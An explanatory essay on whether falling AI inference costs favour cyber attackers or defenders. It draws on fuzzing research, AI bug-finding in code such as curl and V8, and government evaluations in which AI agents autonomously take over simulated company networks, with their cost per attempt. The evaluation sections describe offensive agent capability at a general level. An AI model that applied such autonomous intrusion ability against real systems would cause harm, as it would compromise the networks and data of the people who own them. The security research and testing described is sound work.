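# Who gains more as inference compute gets cheaper, attackers or defenders

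## What gets cheaper and how to tell who gains

Computer security is largely a contest over mistakes in software. Attackers look for these mistakes to break into systems and take money or information, while defenders try to find and repair them first. Both now use AI models for part of the search, and the price of AI work of a given quality falls several-fold every year. It is unclear which side gains more from this. An attacker can choose one target and when to strike, while a defender has to protect everything it owns, all the time. However, only the defender can repair the mistakes it finds.

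Attackers and defenders both buy inference compute, the computing needed to run an AI model after its developer has trained it. Models read and write text as tokens, fragments of about four characters or three-quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the million tokens. Users can set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens times the price per token. A search through a large program can use many millions of tokens because the model repeatedly reads code, runs a test and reads the result.

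### One flaw, from discovery to repair

For example, 5,000 dental practices might use the same booking program. The program should check that anyone who asks for a patient's file has the right to see it, but a programmer forgot the check on one rarely used screen. This omission is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. It may remain for years without harming anybody.

Then someone notices the flaw. A criminal will develop an exploit, a working method of using it to gain access, money or control. An honest outsider will report it to the company that makes the program. The company's staff start by triaging the reports, which means checking which are real and deciding which flaws to repair first. They then write and publish a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

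A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. If a dental practice puts off an update for three weeks, it stays vulnerable for those three weeks, and attackers can now use the published patch to help locate the flaw. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Cheaper AI can help people find flaws, write exploits, sort reports and draft patches, but it does much less to stop staff from postponing updates.

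### Three things that people call cheaper

An AI search can get cheaper because each token costs less, because the model needs fewer tokens, or because a new model can do a job that earlier models couldn't do at any price. Headlines often conflate the three.

The price per token is the easiest measure to follow. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, in 2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of what language models cost and can do. The price roughly halved every year. Better chips explain part of the drop. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

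The number of tokens needed for a task can change separately from the price per token. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which gives these figures, calculates that the cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Anyone who tracked only the price per token would have wrongly concluded that the work had become more expensive.

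*The falling cost of a hack* (Xint, 2026) gives a small price history for a new ability in security. Xint sells AI tools that look for flaws, so these are a vendor's figures. Its researchers tested whether generally available models could find one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In the earliest test, which Xint dates to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

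Going from a failed run at $350 to a success at $43 looks like a new ability, although one failure doesn't show that a $3,500 run would also have failed. The drop from $43 to $4.24, about tenfold in two months, is an existing ability getting cheaper. But the testers knew there was a flaw to find. Someone searching without that knowledge also pays for searches that find nothing. None of these figures includes the cost of a patch.

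### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

For the contest between attackers and defenders, the most useful series is the price of a fixed ability: what it costs to get a result of a given quality, whatever mix of cheaper tokens and fewer tokens brought the cost down. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled one from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark (a standard test) by the lowest price on offer at the time. Then they fitted

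log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where the logit stretches out the two ends of the scoring scale, and c is the yearly change in cost with the score held constant. Among the models that were the best buy when they appeared, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The headline figure is five- to tenfold a year. At that rate a search that costs $10,000 today costs $1,000 to $2,000 next year and $100 to $400 the year after.

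None of these benchmarks tests how well models find flaws. The closest is SWE-bench Verified, on which models fix faults in real software projects. The estimate that costs there fell 4.7-fold a year comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, where a value below 1 would mean that costs rose. Newly reached abilities seem to get cheaper fastest. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

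Epoch AI now puts the yearly fall in inference prices, very roughly, at five- to tenfold. Its larger 2025 estimates still circulate, and range from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task and performance level. They were based on prices per token, without adjusting for how much more text newer models write before they answer, and Epoch AI has since called them less than ideal evidence.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, because competition leaves little profit margin in the price of running them. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this estimate but warns that it rests on two benchmarks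 and a small share of open models over a short period. If the estimate is about right, most of the fall would continue even if chips stopped improving, and neither attackers nor defenders could keep the benefit to themselves.

### The best attempt costs more every year

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks went up, by 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain with a small sum how both can be true. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next one per cent of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, then the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The two movements were still under way in November 2026, when *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, described falling token prices at any given level of ability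 alongside exponential growth in what each user and each agent consumes. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps on its own.)

It is harder to say how steeply costs rise for long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) takes its costs from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For each hour of human work replaced, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. Ord calls his evidence moderate. His method probably overstates the hourly cost, because it divides a spending limit high enough for the longest tasks by the length of a mid-length one. Some of the prices for OpenAI models were also only METR's estimates. The last gains in performance are still the expensive ones, even if the exact figures are unreliable.

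Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that attackers may come to gain more because of this rising cost. Ordinary security software costs next to nothing to run once written, so a firm can run it on every machine, and Withers thinks this kind of automation has, on balance, helped defenders. But if the most powerful tools need heavy spending on inference, the defender's bill grows with the number of systems to cover, while the attacker pays only for the few it picks.

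Some made-up figures show where the argument could fail. A company has 400 programs, and the best available search costs $5,000 per program. Searching them all costs $2 million, while an attacker who picks two pays $10,000. A year later the same search costs a tenth as much, so the company can search everything for $200,000, which it may well be able to afford. But by then the attacker can spend $10,000 on a newer and better search of the same two programs. The company is safe only if the newer search finds little that last year's would have missed.

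Withers agrees that this is the central question. He grants that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. He says the extent of the problem depends on how strongly the best tools respond to extra inference spending, and he expects it to matter most with motivated, well-resourced attackers. He explains that he discussed the possibility at such length because the consequences would be serious, not because the evidence for it is stronger. Researchers have measured what agents achieve as their token budgets grow.

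The two price trends matter for different attackers. A hostile state can pay for frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses national AI capability, argues that a defender who waits for the cheap version will by definition lag behind what its adversaries may deploy. Xint argues that most organisations instead face an ordinary attacker with an off-the-shelf model and a credit card. The falling price of last year's capability matters more for that kind of attacker.

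### One flaw against all

Withers's argument rests on the idea that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender must find them all, which is much older than today's AI. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* credits it to Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found the economics of security. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) made the case with two invented characters.

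Suppose a product as large as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear, on average. Together, they produce one failure every thousand hours. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to get into a British Army computer. He can spare a thousand hours a year, so he finds one bug. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has ten million hours of testing a year and finds 10,000 bugs, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own inputs and overstates Brian's chance.) Brian would need nearly 700 million hours, compared with Paddy's thousand, to have an even chance of finding that bug.

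Anderson saw ways the attacker's advantage might shrink. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, though that is still far less effort than Brian's. A single fix, such as a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program), might remove a whole class of bugs. Engineers could also make the part that security depends on small enough to search completely, but he thought this unlikely to happen soon because it would make application developers' work harder.

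A year later, Anderson repeated the claim in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, along with a result more relevant to falling prices: under reasonable assumptions, anything that makes bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. After long testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a bug is about K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K reflects the initial quality of the code. If every test becomes ten times cheaper, the attacker runs ten tests where it used to run one, but the defender has also run ten times as many, which makes each of the attacker's tests a tenth as likely to succeed. The attacker therefore has about the same chance of finding a bug as before.

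The attacker's and defender's gains cancel only once the defender has searched at the new price and fixed the bugs it found. When the price drops, all of the defender's past testing was done at the old price, so by the same formula the attacker is ten times better off for a while. Paddy's advantage depends on two people who search the same software rarely finding the same bug, an assumption that later researchers have tested.

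### Four measures of gain

Even with a full record of who found which flaw, the answer to which side gains more can depend on how gain is measured. One measure is the attackers' profit, which is what they take minus what they spend. Another is the number of successful attacks. A third is the defenders' total cost, which is their losses plus their spending on security. It includes spending because a firm that spends $15,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss ends up worse off. A fourth is the return on the next dollar spent, which is the extra money it would bring an attacker or the losses it would spare a defender.

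These measures can give different results for the same fall in price. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 firms over one year. The cost of a break-in attempt falls tenfold between the two columns. Attackers respond by trying far more often and going after less valuable targets. The firms also buy cheap AI and use it to block a larger share of the attempts and notice the rest sooner, so each break-in does less damage.

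| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Attempts | 50 | 400 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 40 |
| Attackers' takings per success | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Attackers' profit, all together | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's loss per success | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Average loss per firm | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Security spending per firm | $8,000 | $13,000 |
| Total cost per firm | $18,000 | $19,000 |

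Successful attacks double while the average loss per firm falls by 40%, so whether defenders seem to have gained depends on whether we count break-ins or losses. The attackers' profit drops by more than half, but the firms are worse off too, because their extra spending on security exceeds what they save in losses. Attackers and defenders can both lose, as they do here, where the gain goes to companies that sell security products.

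Calculating the return on the next dollar requires two further assumptions. The first is that another $100,000 would have bought the attackers five more attempts and one more success before the price fell, and fifty more attempts and five more successes afterwards. Their return on an extra dollar then rises from $1.00 to $1.50. The second is that another $1 million of security spending across all the firms prevents four break-ins in either year. The firms' return falls from $2.00 to $0.60, because each break-in has become less costly. On this measure the attackers gained a good deal, even though their profit collapsed that same year. If their return stays well above a dollar, that would suggest something other than compute is limiting them, such as a shortage of people who can turn access into money.

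Security spending alone is a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders are winning. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reports that American banks had to refund customers who disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally insist that their machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and grew careless. The same review cites work by Arora and colleagues that found mixed effects from making software flaws public. Software makers issued patches faster and the number of reported flaws fell over time, but the number of attacks rose.

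Who gains also depends on whose costs we count. Anderson noted that a computer owner who would pay $100 for protection against attack would hardly pay $1 to stop the same machine from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The dentist with the unpatched booking program is in a similar position, because patients bear much of the loss from a leaked file, and their losses don't appear in the practice's accounts.

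## How many more flaws a larger search finds

When the price of searching falls tenfold, the same money pays for ten times as much searching but finds fewer than ten times as many flaws, because the easy ones turn up first. The best measurements of how fast the returns shrink come from fuzzing, an older and simpler kind of automatic search that needs no AI model.

### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing a program means feeding it a huge number of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. For a program that displays pictures, the search tool, called a fuzzer, starts from a few ordinary picture files, called seeds. It copies one, changes a few bytes at random and gives the result to the program. The program nearly always shows a garbled picture or an error message. Occasionally it crashes, and the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can find out why. The fuzzer then moves on to the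 next file, and on many programs it tests more than a thousand a second.

Most current fuzzers also record which parts of the code each file triggers. If a file triggers code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps it and later modifies it further. Over hours or days, this lets the search reach parts of the program that purely random files would hardly ever reach.

In the early 1990s Miller and colleagues tried random strings on 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Raise or Check?*. But some crashes aren't security problems, and a fuzzer that watches for crashes misses security problems that don't cause one. With the missing permission check in the dentists' booking program, for example, the program would hand over the patient's file without crashing, and the fuzzer would go on to the next input.

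### Twice the machines

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how extra machines affect what fuzzing finds. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the times recorded in single-machine runs. If every time in a six-hour run is divided by eight, a crash found after four hours becomes one that eight machines would find in thirty minutes. A "machine" in their results is therefore a unit of speed, based on the number of inputs tried per minute.

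They drew three empirical laws from the data. One is that twice the machines find the same flaws in half the time. By their figures, 512 machines would need less than a minute to produce the 166 crashes that take one machine nearly six hours. That result comes from dividing every time by 512, so the law is more an assumption than a finding. It assumes that machines can share their work without delay.

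Each further flaw takes exponentially more machines to find. Every doubling of the machines adds about the same number of new flaws, whether from one machine to two or from 128 to 256. Böhme and Falk tested this logarithmic law on 25 programs that Google uses to compare fuzzers, each with a known vulnerability. A straight line fitted to the number of flaws found against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation. This result reflects how the finds thinned out over the hours of real runs, and the rescaling can't produce it alone.

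The last law concerns the chance of finding a particular flaw in a fixed time. This chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against doublings of the number of machines. While the chance is close to zero, it doubles each time the number of machines doubles, just as a second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning. Growth slows once the chance passes about 63%, and the curve flattens out near certainty.

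Finding one more unknown flaw therefore costs much more than finding a known flaw again. Xint's tenfold price drop was for a known flaw. Someone who kept spending the old amount could find that same flaw ten times, but if AI searches follow the same law, the extra searching would add only a few new flaws.

### The discovery curve

A short calculation explains the law. Number the flaws in a program 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let pᵢ be the chance that one random input triggers flaw i. The chance that an input misses this flaw is 1 − pᵢ. The chance that n inputs in a row all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them hits is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the discovery curve, the expected number of different flaws that a search of n inputs finds:

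S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Twice as many machines try 2n inputs in the same time, so 2n replaces n. Each flaw contributes its own S-shaped curve, and the total depends on how widely the curves are spread. The table lists six hypothetical flaws, each ten times harder to hit than the one above it.

| Inputs tried | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw with p = 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
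| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Expected flaws found** | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Same total if all six were 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Each tenfold increase in searching finds one more flaw, or about 0.3 per doubling. At any budget, the search is certain to find the easy flaws and very unlikely to find the hardest, so more searching mainly improves the chance of finding the one or two in between. In the last row, where all six flaws are equally hard, the search finds almost nothing at first, then nearly everything within two steps, and then nothing more. Böhme and Falk accept that their law fails in such a case. It holds when the flaws' difficulties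 spread over many orders of magnitude, and they infer from their measurements that real flaws vary this widely.

Anderson's K/t rule describes the same curve, because adding up K/t over a long period of testing gives K times the logarithm of t.

The law determines the shape of the curve, but its steepness depends on how many flaws there are at each level of difficulty. Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 flaws whose difficulty ranged over 32 doublings, and each doubling of the search found about 31 more. Attackers can keep finding flaws in a carelessly written program at budgets where they would find almost none in a well-maintained one, even though both programs follow the law.

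### An attacker with 5 million machines

Böhme and Falk open their paper with a hypothetical about Google, which had fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. In the hypothetical, a month on 25,000 machines turns up nothing new. Google then uses 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, for another month, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. Next, an attacker runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding a critical flaw that Google missed at about 15% or less. They expect an attacker with 250 million machines to find five such flaws or fewer.

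These two answers don't fit together. Going from 2.5 million machines to 250 million is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. If 6.6 doublings yield five flaws, one doubling yields

5 × log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.75 flaws.

An attacker who expects to find 0.75 flaws has about a 53% chance of finding at least one, if the finds are independent. The paper doesn't show how it got 15%, but log 2 / log 100 is 0.15, which would be the correct expected number of flaws if Google's hundredfold search had found one. It found five, so the most likely explanation is that the calculation left out the factor of five.

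Even 0.75 is a little low for an attacker who starts from scratch. That attacker draws new random inputs, so the two searches together are three times the size of Google's alone, and the same formula gives about 1.2 flaws. But Böhme and Falk present their law as a ceiling, so all these figures would be lower if returns shrink faster than it implies.

On the corrected figure, Google's enormous search protects it much less than the paper implies. Its protection comes mostly from the attacker's costs, because an even chance of finding one critical flaw requires paying for a search twice as large as any Google has ever run. Lower prices reduce that cost for everyone. A tenfold drop lets the same budget pay for 3.3 more doublings of the search, so in this example whichever side uses the lower prices first would find about 2.5 more critical flaws.

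### How far to trust the law

Böhme and Falk's tests were easier for the fuzzer than the Google example is. The 263 programs in their largest set came with seeds refined by earlier fuzzing, and with those seeds many runs soon stopped reaching new code. Böhme and Falk therefore ran the fuzzer without them. They also left out programs that crashed or levelled off in the first few minutes. As a result, they mostly measured the early part of the curve, where a fuzzer starts with nothing, while the Google example concerns the late part.

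They also had few flaws to count. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run could find at most one flaw, and most of the data measure how much code the fuzzer reached. That is a reasonable stand-in for flaws found, but a fuzzer can reach a line of code without finding the flaw in it.

Real machines don't share their finds instantly either. In a small test, 32 fuzzers that didn't share discoveries did little better than 32 that didn't learn from earlier inputs. Real searches therefore take more compute than the rescaled clock suggests.

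The curve for a single program can flatten or steepen. Böhme and Falk ran AFL on six programs, and for three of them each doubling of the machines brought a smaller gain than the last. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, by one of the two measures. On LibXML2, a library that reads a common document format, the amount of code reached grew slowly, then suddenly began to climb faster. Böhme and Falk kept the runs going for three months and found two straight lines with different slopes, so extrapolating from the slow stretch would have badly underestimated the later growth.

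The law's largest limit is that it only describes doing more of the same search. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their findings, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of generating inputs "can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude". Böhme and Falk agreed, and advised people who had stopped finding flaws to build smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines. Targeting the search better also helps. Kato and colleagues simulated extra fuzzing on 15 projects and compared ways to allocate it. The extra fuzzing took 92 sessions per vulnerability found when a statistical model picked the days on which a risky change seemed likely, compared with 172 under a simple rule, which saves nearly as much as halving the price of a machine.

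### Programs that keep changing

The law also assumes that the program doesn't change, but most programs do. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service rebuilds more than a thousand open-source projects, usually once a day, and fuzzes each new version for around ten minutes by default. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.12 million of these sessions across 878 projects.

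The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second found one in 20%. The share first dropped below 5% in the 26th session. It then stayed near 2.2% for more than 2,000 sessions, after which there was too little data.

The early drop looks like the logarithmic law, but the long tail doesn't. If the total grows with the logarithm of the number of sessions, the finds in each session should be roughly proportional to one over the session's number. Starting from 20% in the second session, that gives about 1.5% in the 26th and 0.04% in the thousandth. The comparison is rough, because Shirai and colleagues counted projects with at least one bug rather than individual bugs. Still, 2.2% is about fifty times the 0.04% expected if a fuzzer were working through a fixed stock of old mistakes.

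New mistakes probably explain most of the difference. Kato and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz detected had been introduced recently. Shirai and colleagues found signs of the same thing. The share of a project's code that the fuzzer reached had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 39% of the sessions that didn't. In more than a third of the sessions that found a bug after a change, the share had gone down, which usually happens because programmers have added code.

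A defender who fuzzes every day is therefore working through the existing flaws, with ever smaller returns, while also catching new flaws soon after they arrive, with returns that hold steady as long as people keep writing code. It isn't clear how well defenders catch the new flaws. According to Kato and colleagues, one study of OSS-Fuzz found that it discovers most regressions (faults that a change introduces into something that used to work) within a week. Another found that the median bug lasted 324 days from its introduction to its repair, with only about two days of that coming after OSS-Fuzz detected it. The two studies probably counted different bugs. Going by the second study's median, an attacker with a better fuzzer has most of a year to find a bug before OSS-Fuzz does.

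One result is weak evidence against the logarithmic law. Across all the projects, the median share of code that the fuzzers reached rose almost in a straight line as the number of sessions grew, with no sign of levelling off. But within a typical project, the number of sessions and the share reached were almost uncorrelated (the median correlation was 0.006). Fewer projects have data for 2,000 sessions than for 200, so the rise may partly reflect which projects remained in the data.

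### AI finds in code already fuzzed for years

In the formula, pᵢ depends on the tool as well as on the flaw. A fuzzer that watches for crashes has a pᵢ of zero for the missing check in the booking program, however many machines run it. An AI model that reads the code might find the omission on its first pass. A new kind of search therefore starts its own curve instead of continuing the old one, and it starts near the bottom, where finding each flaw still takes little compute. If that is right, AI systems should have found many flaws in code where fuzzers had nearly stopped finding any.

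V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a good test because Google's fuzzers had already found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome by 2020. The system in *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) starts from a known bug and has AI agents reason about the code to look for similar ones. It found 40 bugs in V8, three of them duplicates, and earned $35,000 in bug bounties, which software owners pay to outsiders who report flaws. Several were complicated logic errors, which ordinary fuzzing struggles to find. The same starting bugs led to five more in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 14 in Safari's. The paper lists cost-effectiveness as an open problem, so these results are better evidence that agents can find bugs that fuzzing has missed than of how many more they would find with extra compute.

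Independent firms assessed a larger sample, 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and confirmed 90.6% of them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, rates the model as expert on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years.

Lbath and colleagues also looked for the effect in the CVE list, the main public register of software vulnerabilities. It gained 39,638 entries from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among the entries where they could date the faulty code, 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old appeared per month in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025. A new curve would produce this kind of increase, since a ten-year-old flaw in widely used code has usually survived a lot of searching. But outside the Linux kernel,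 they could date only 2 to 3% of the entries.

It isn't clear from the register whether people searched differently or just searched more. Under the logarithmic law, doubling the amount of new searching finds about twice as many flaws, as long as the new searching is small compared with all earlier searching. The number of entries that name a finder rose to 2.1 times the figure a year earlier, and the number of different finders they credit rose to 2.6 times. More people using the old tools could in principle explain that increase. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, though the true share may be higher because most entries name no tool. The flaws found in individual, heavily fuzzed programs are stronger evidence for a new curve than the totals are.

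Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date, and the number of entries was still rising in October. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that the supply is practically unlimited. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, so nobody can count on making a complete list of a program's vulnerabilities. Spring would rather spend money on fast patching and attack-resistant systems than on finding every flaw. The theorem is sound but settles less than he suggests, because it doesn't establish how much the next flaw in a particular program will cost to find or how much harm it could do.

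Curl, a data transfer tool included with Windows and macOS, gives a better idea of both. In March 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ran an AI code analyser's most thorough scan on it. The scan listed almost 100 issues, of which he judged 80 to 90% accurate and none terrible (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). A month later he plotted the project's bug fixes and saw no sign of a decline, though he called the data from a single project very weak evidence (Stenberg, *Approaching zero bugs?*, 2026). By late May Mythos had scanned curl for the first time and found one low-severity problem (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

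Curl had many more flaws than that one scan suggested. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 security fixes for the October release, including one for a high-severity flaw. The previous release had nine. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026). All of curl's releases before October's contain 215 security fixes in total. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 81 came from AI searches, but people using other tools and models clearly found many flaws that Mythos's first scan had missed.

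Most of the flaws left in curl seem to be minor. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November, a scanning service Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. So few were confirmed partly because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg noted that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

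## What AI agents achieve with larger token budgets

An AI agent's returns from extra compute needn't shrink the way a fuzzer's do, because an agent can read what it finds and change its plan. Testers measure these returns by giving an agent the same task with increasing token budgets and recording how often it succeeds. They have tested attack tasks this way much more than defence tasks.

### A simulated company network

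The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Models got further with larger budgets, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July that no model AISI tested had finished the network on less than 30 million tokens,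 so a test with a smaller budget would have missed Mythos Preview's success.

The curve has since levelled off for the strongest of these models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots steps completed against tokens for five models. It counts a curve as level if, at the limit, a tenfold increase in tokens raises it by less than one percentage point. By that standard, the newer Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off much lower, and the other three were still improving. The curves are rough, with only five runs per model, but they suggest that spending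 more on tokens would have done little for the newer Mythos Preview's failed runs.

### The price of an attempt

An attempt on this network costs much less than the $12,500 sometimes quoted. That figure comes from a blog post, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, which concluded from AISI's chart that defenders must spend more tokens than their attackers. The figure is based on a flat price of $125 per million tokens.

 

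Most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that the model rereads at every step, and developers sell those tokens at a steep discount. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on financial software, about 93% of the tokens Claude Opus 4.7 used when writing exploits were reread text billed at the discounted rate, and under 2% were new text.

A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

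AISI gives no price for Mythos Preview. If it cost ten times as much per token as Opus, an attempt would cost $850, and at three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover would cost about $2,800. At $12,500 an attempt, a takeover would cost about $42,000. Many more attackers could afford $2,800 than $42,000.

### A harder network, eight months later

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

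GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In the spring, an $85 run of Opus 4.6 got halfway through an easier network on average. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, since $50 is the price of its quickest run and a setup error gave it a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Even so, going from no successes to 12 out of 12 is a bigger change than any AISI has reported from raising a budget. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend would probably gain more by waiting for the next model than by running the current one for longer.

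### Any target or one target

AISI also keeps a set of shorter tasks called capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI and the security firm Irregular raised the token budgets on such puzzles well above the usual limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is the same logarithmic law that applies to fuzzers. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on these puzzles were still improving at that limit.

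The cause seems to be the same as in fuzzing, where flaws vary widely in difficulty. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget lets agents complete another set of harder tasks. When the budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose sevenfold, from about 2 hours of human work to 14. AISI describes tokens as growing in proportion to human time, but its own round figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour) grow faster.

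Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. On hard tasks, this cost first falls as the token budget grows, because very short runs hardly ever succeed. It later rises, because attempts that have already gone wrong keep using tokens.

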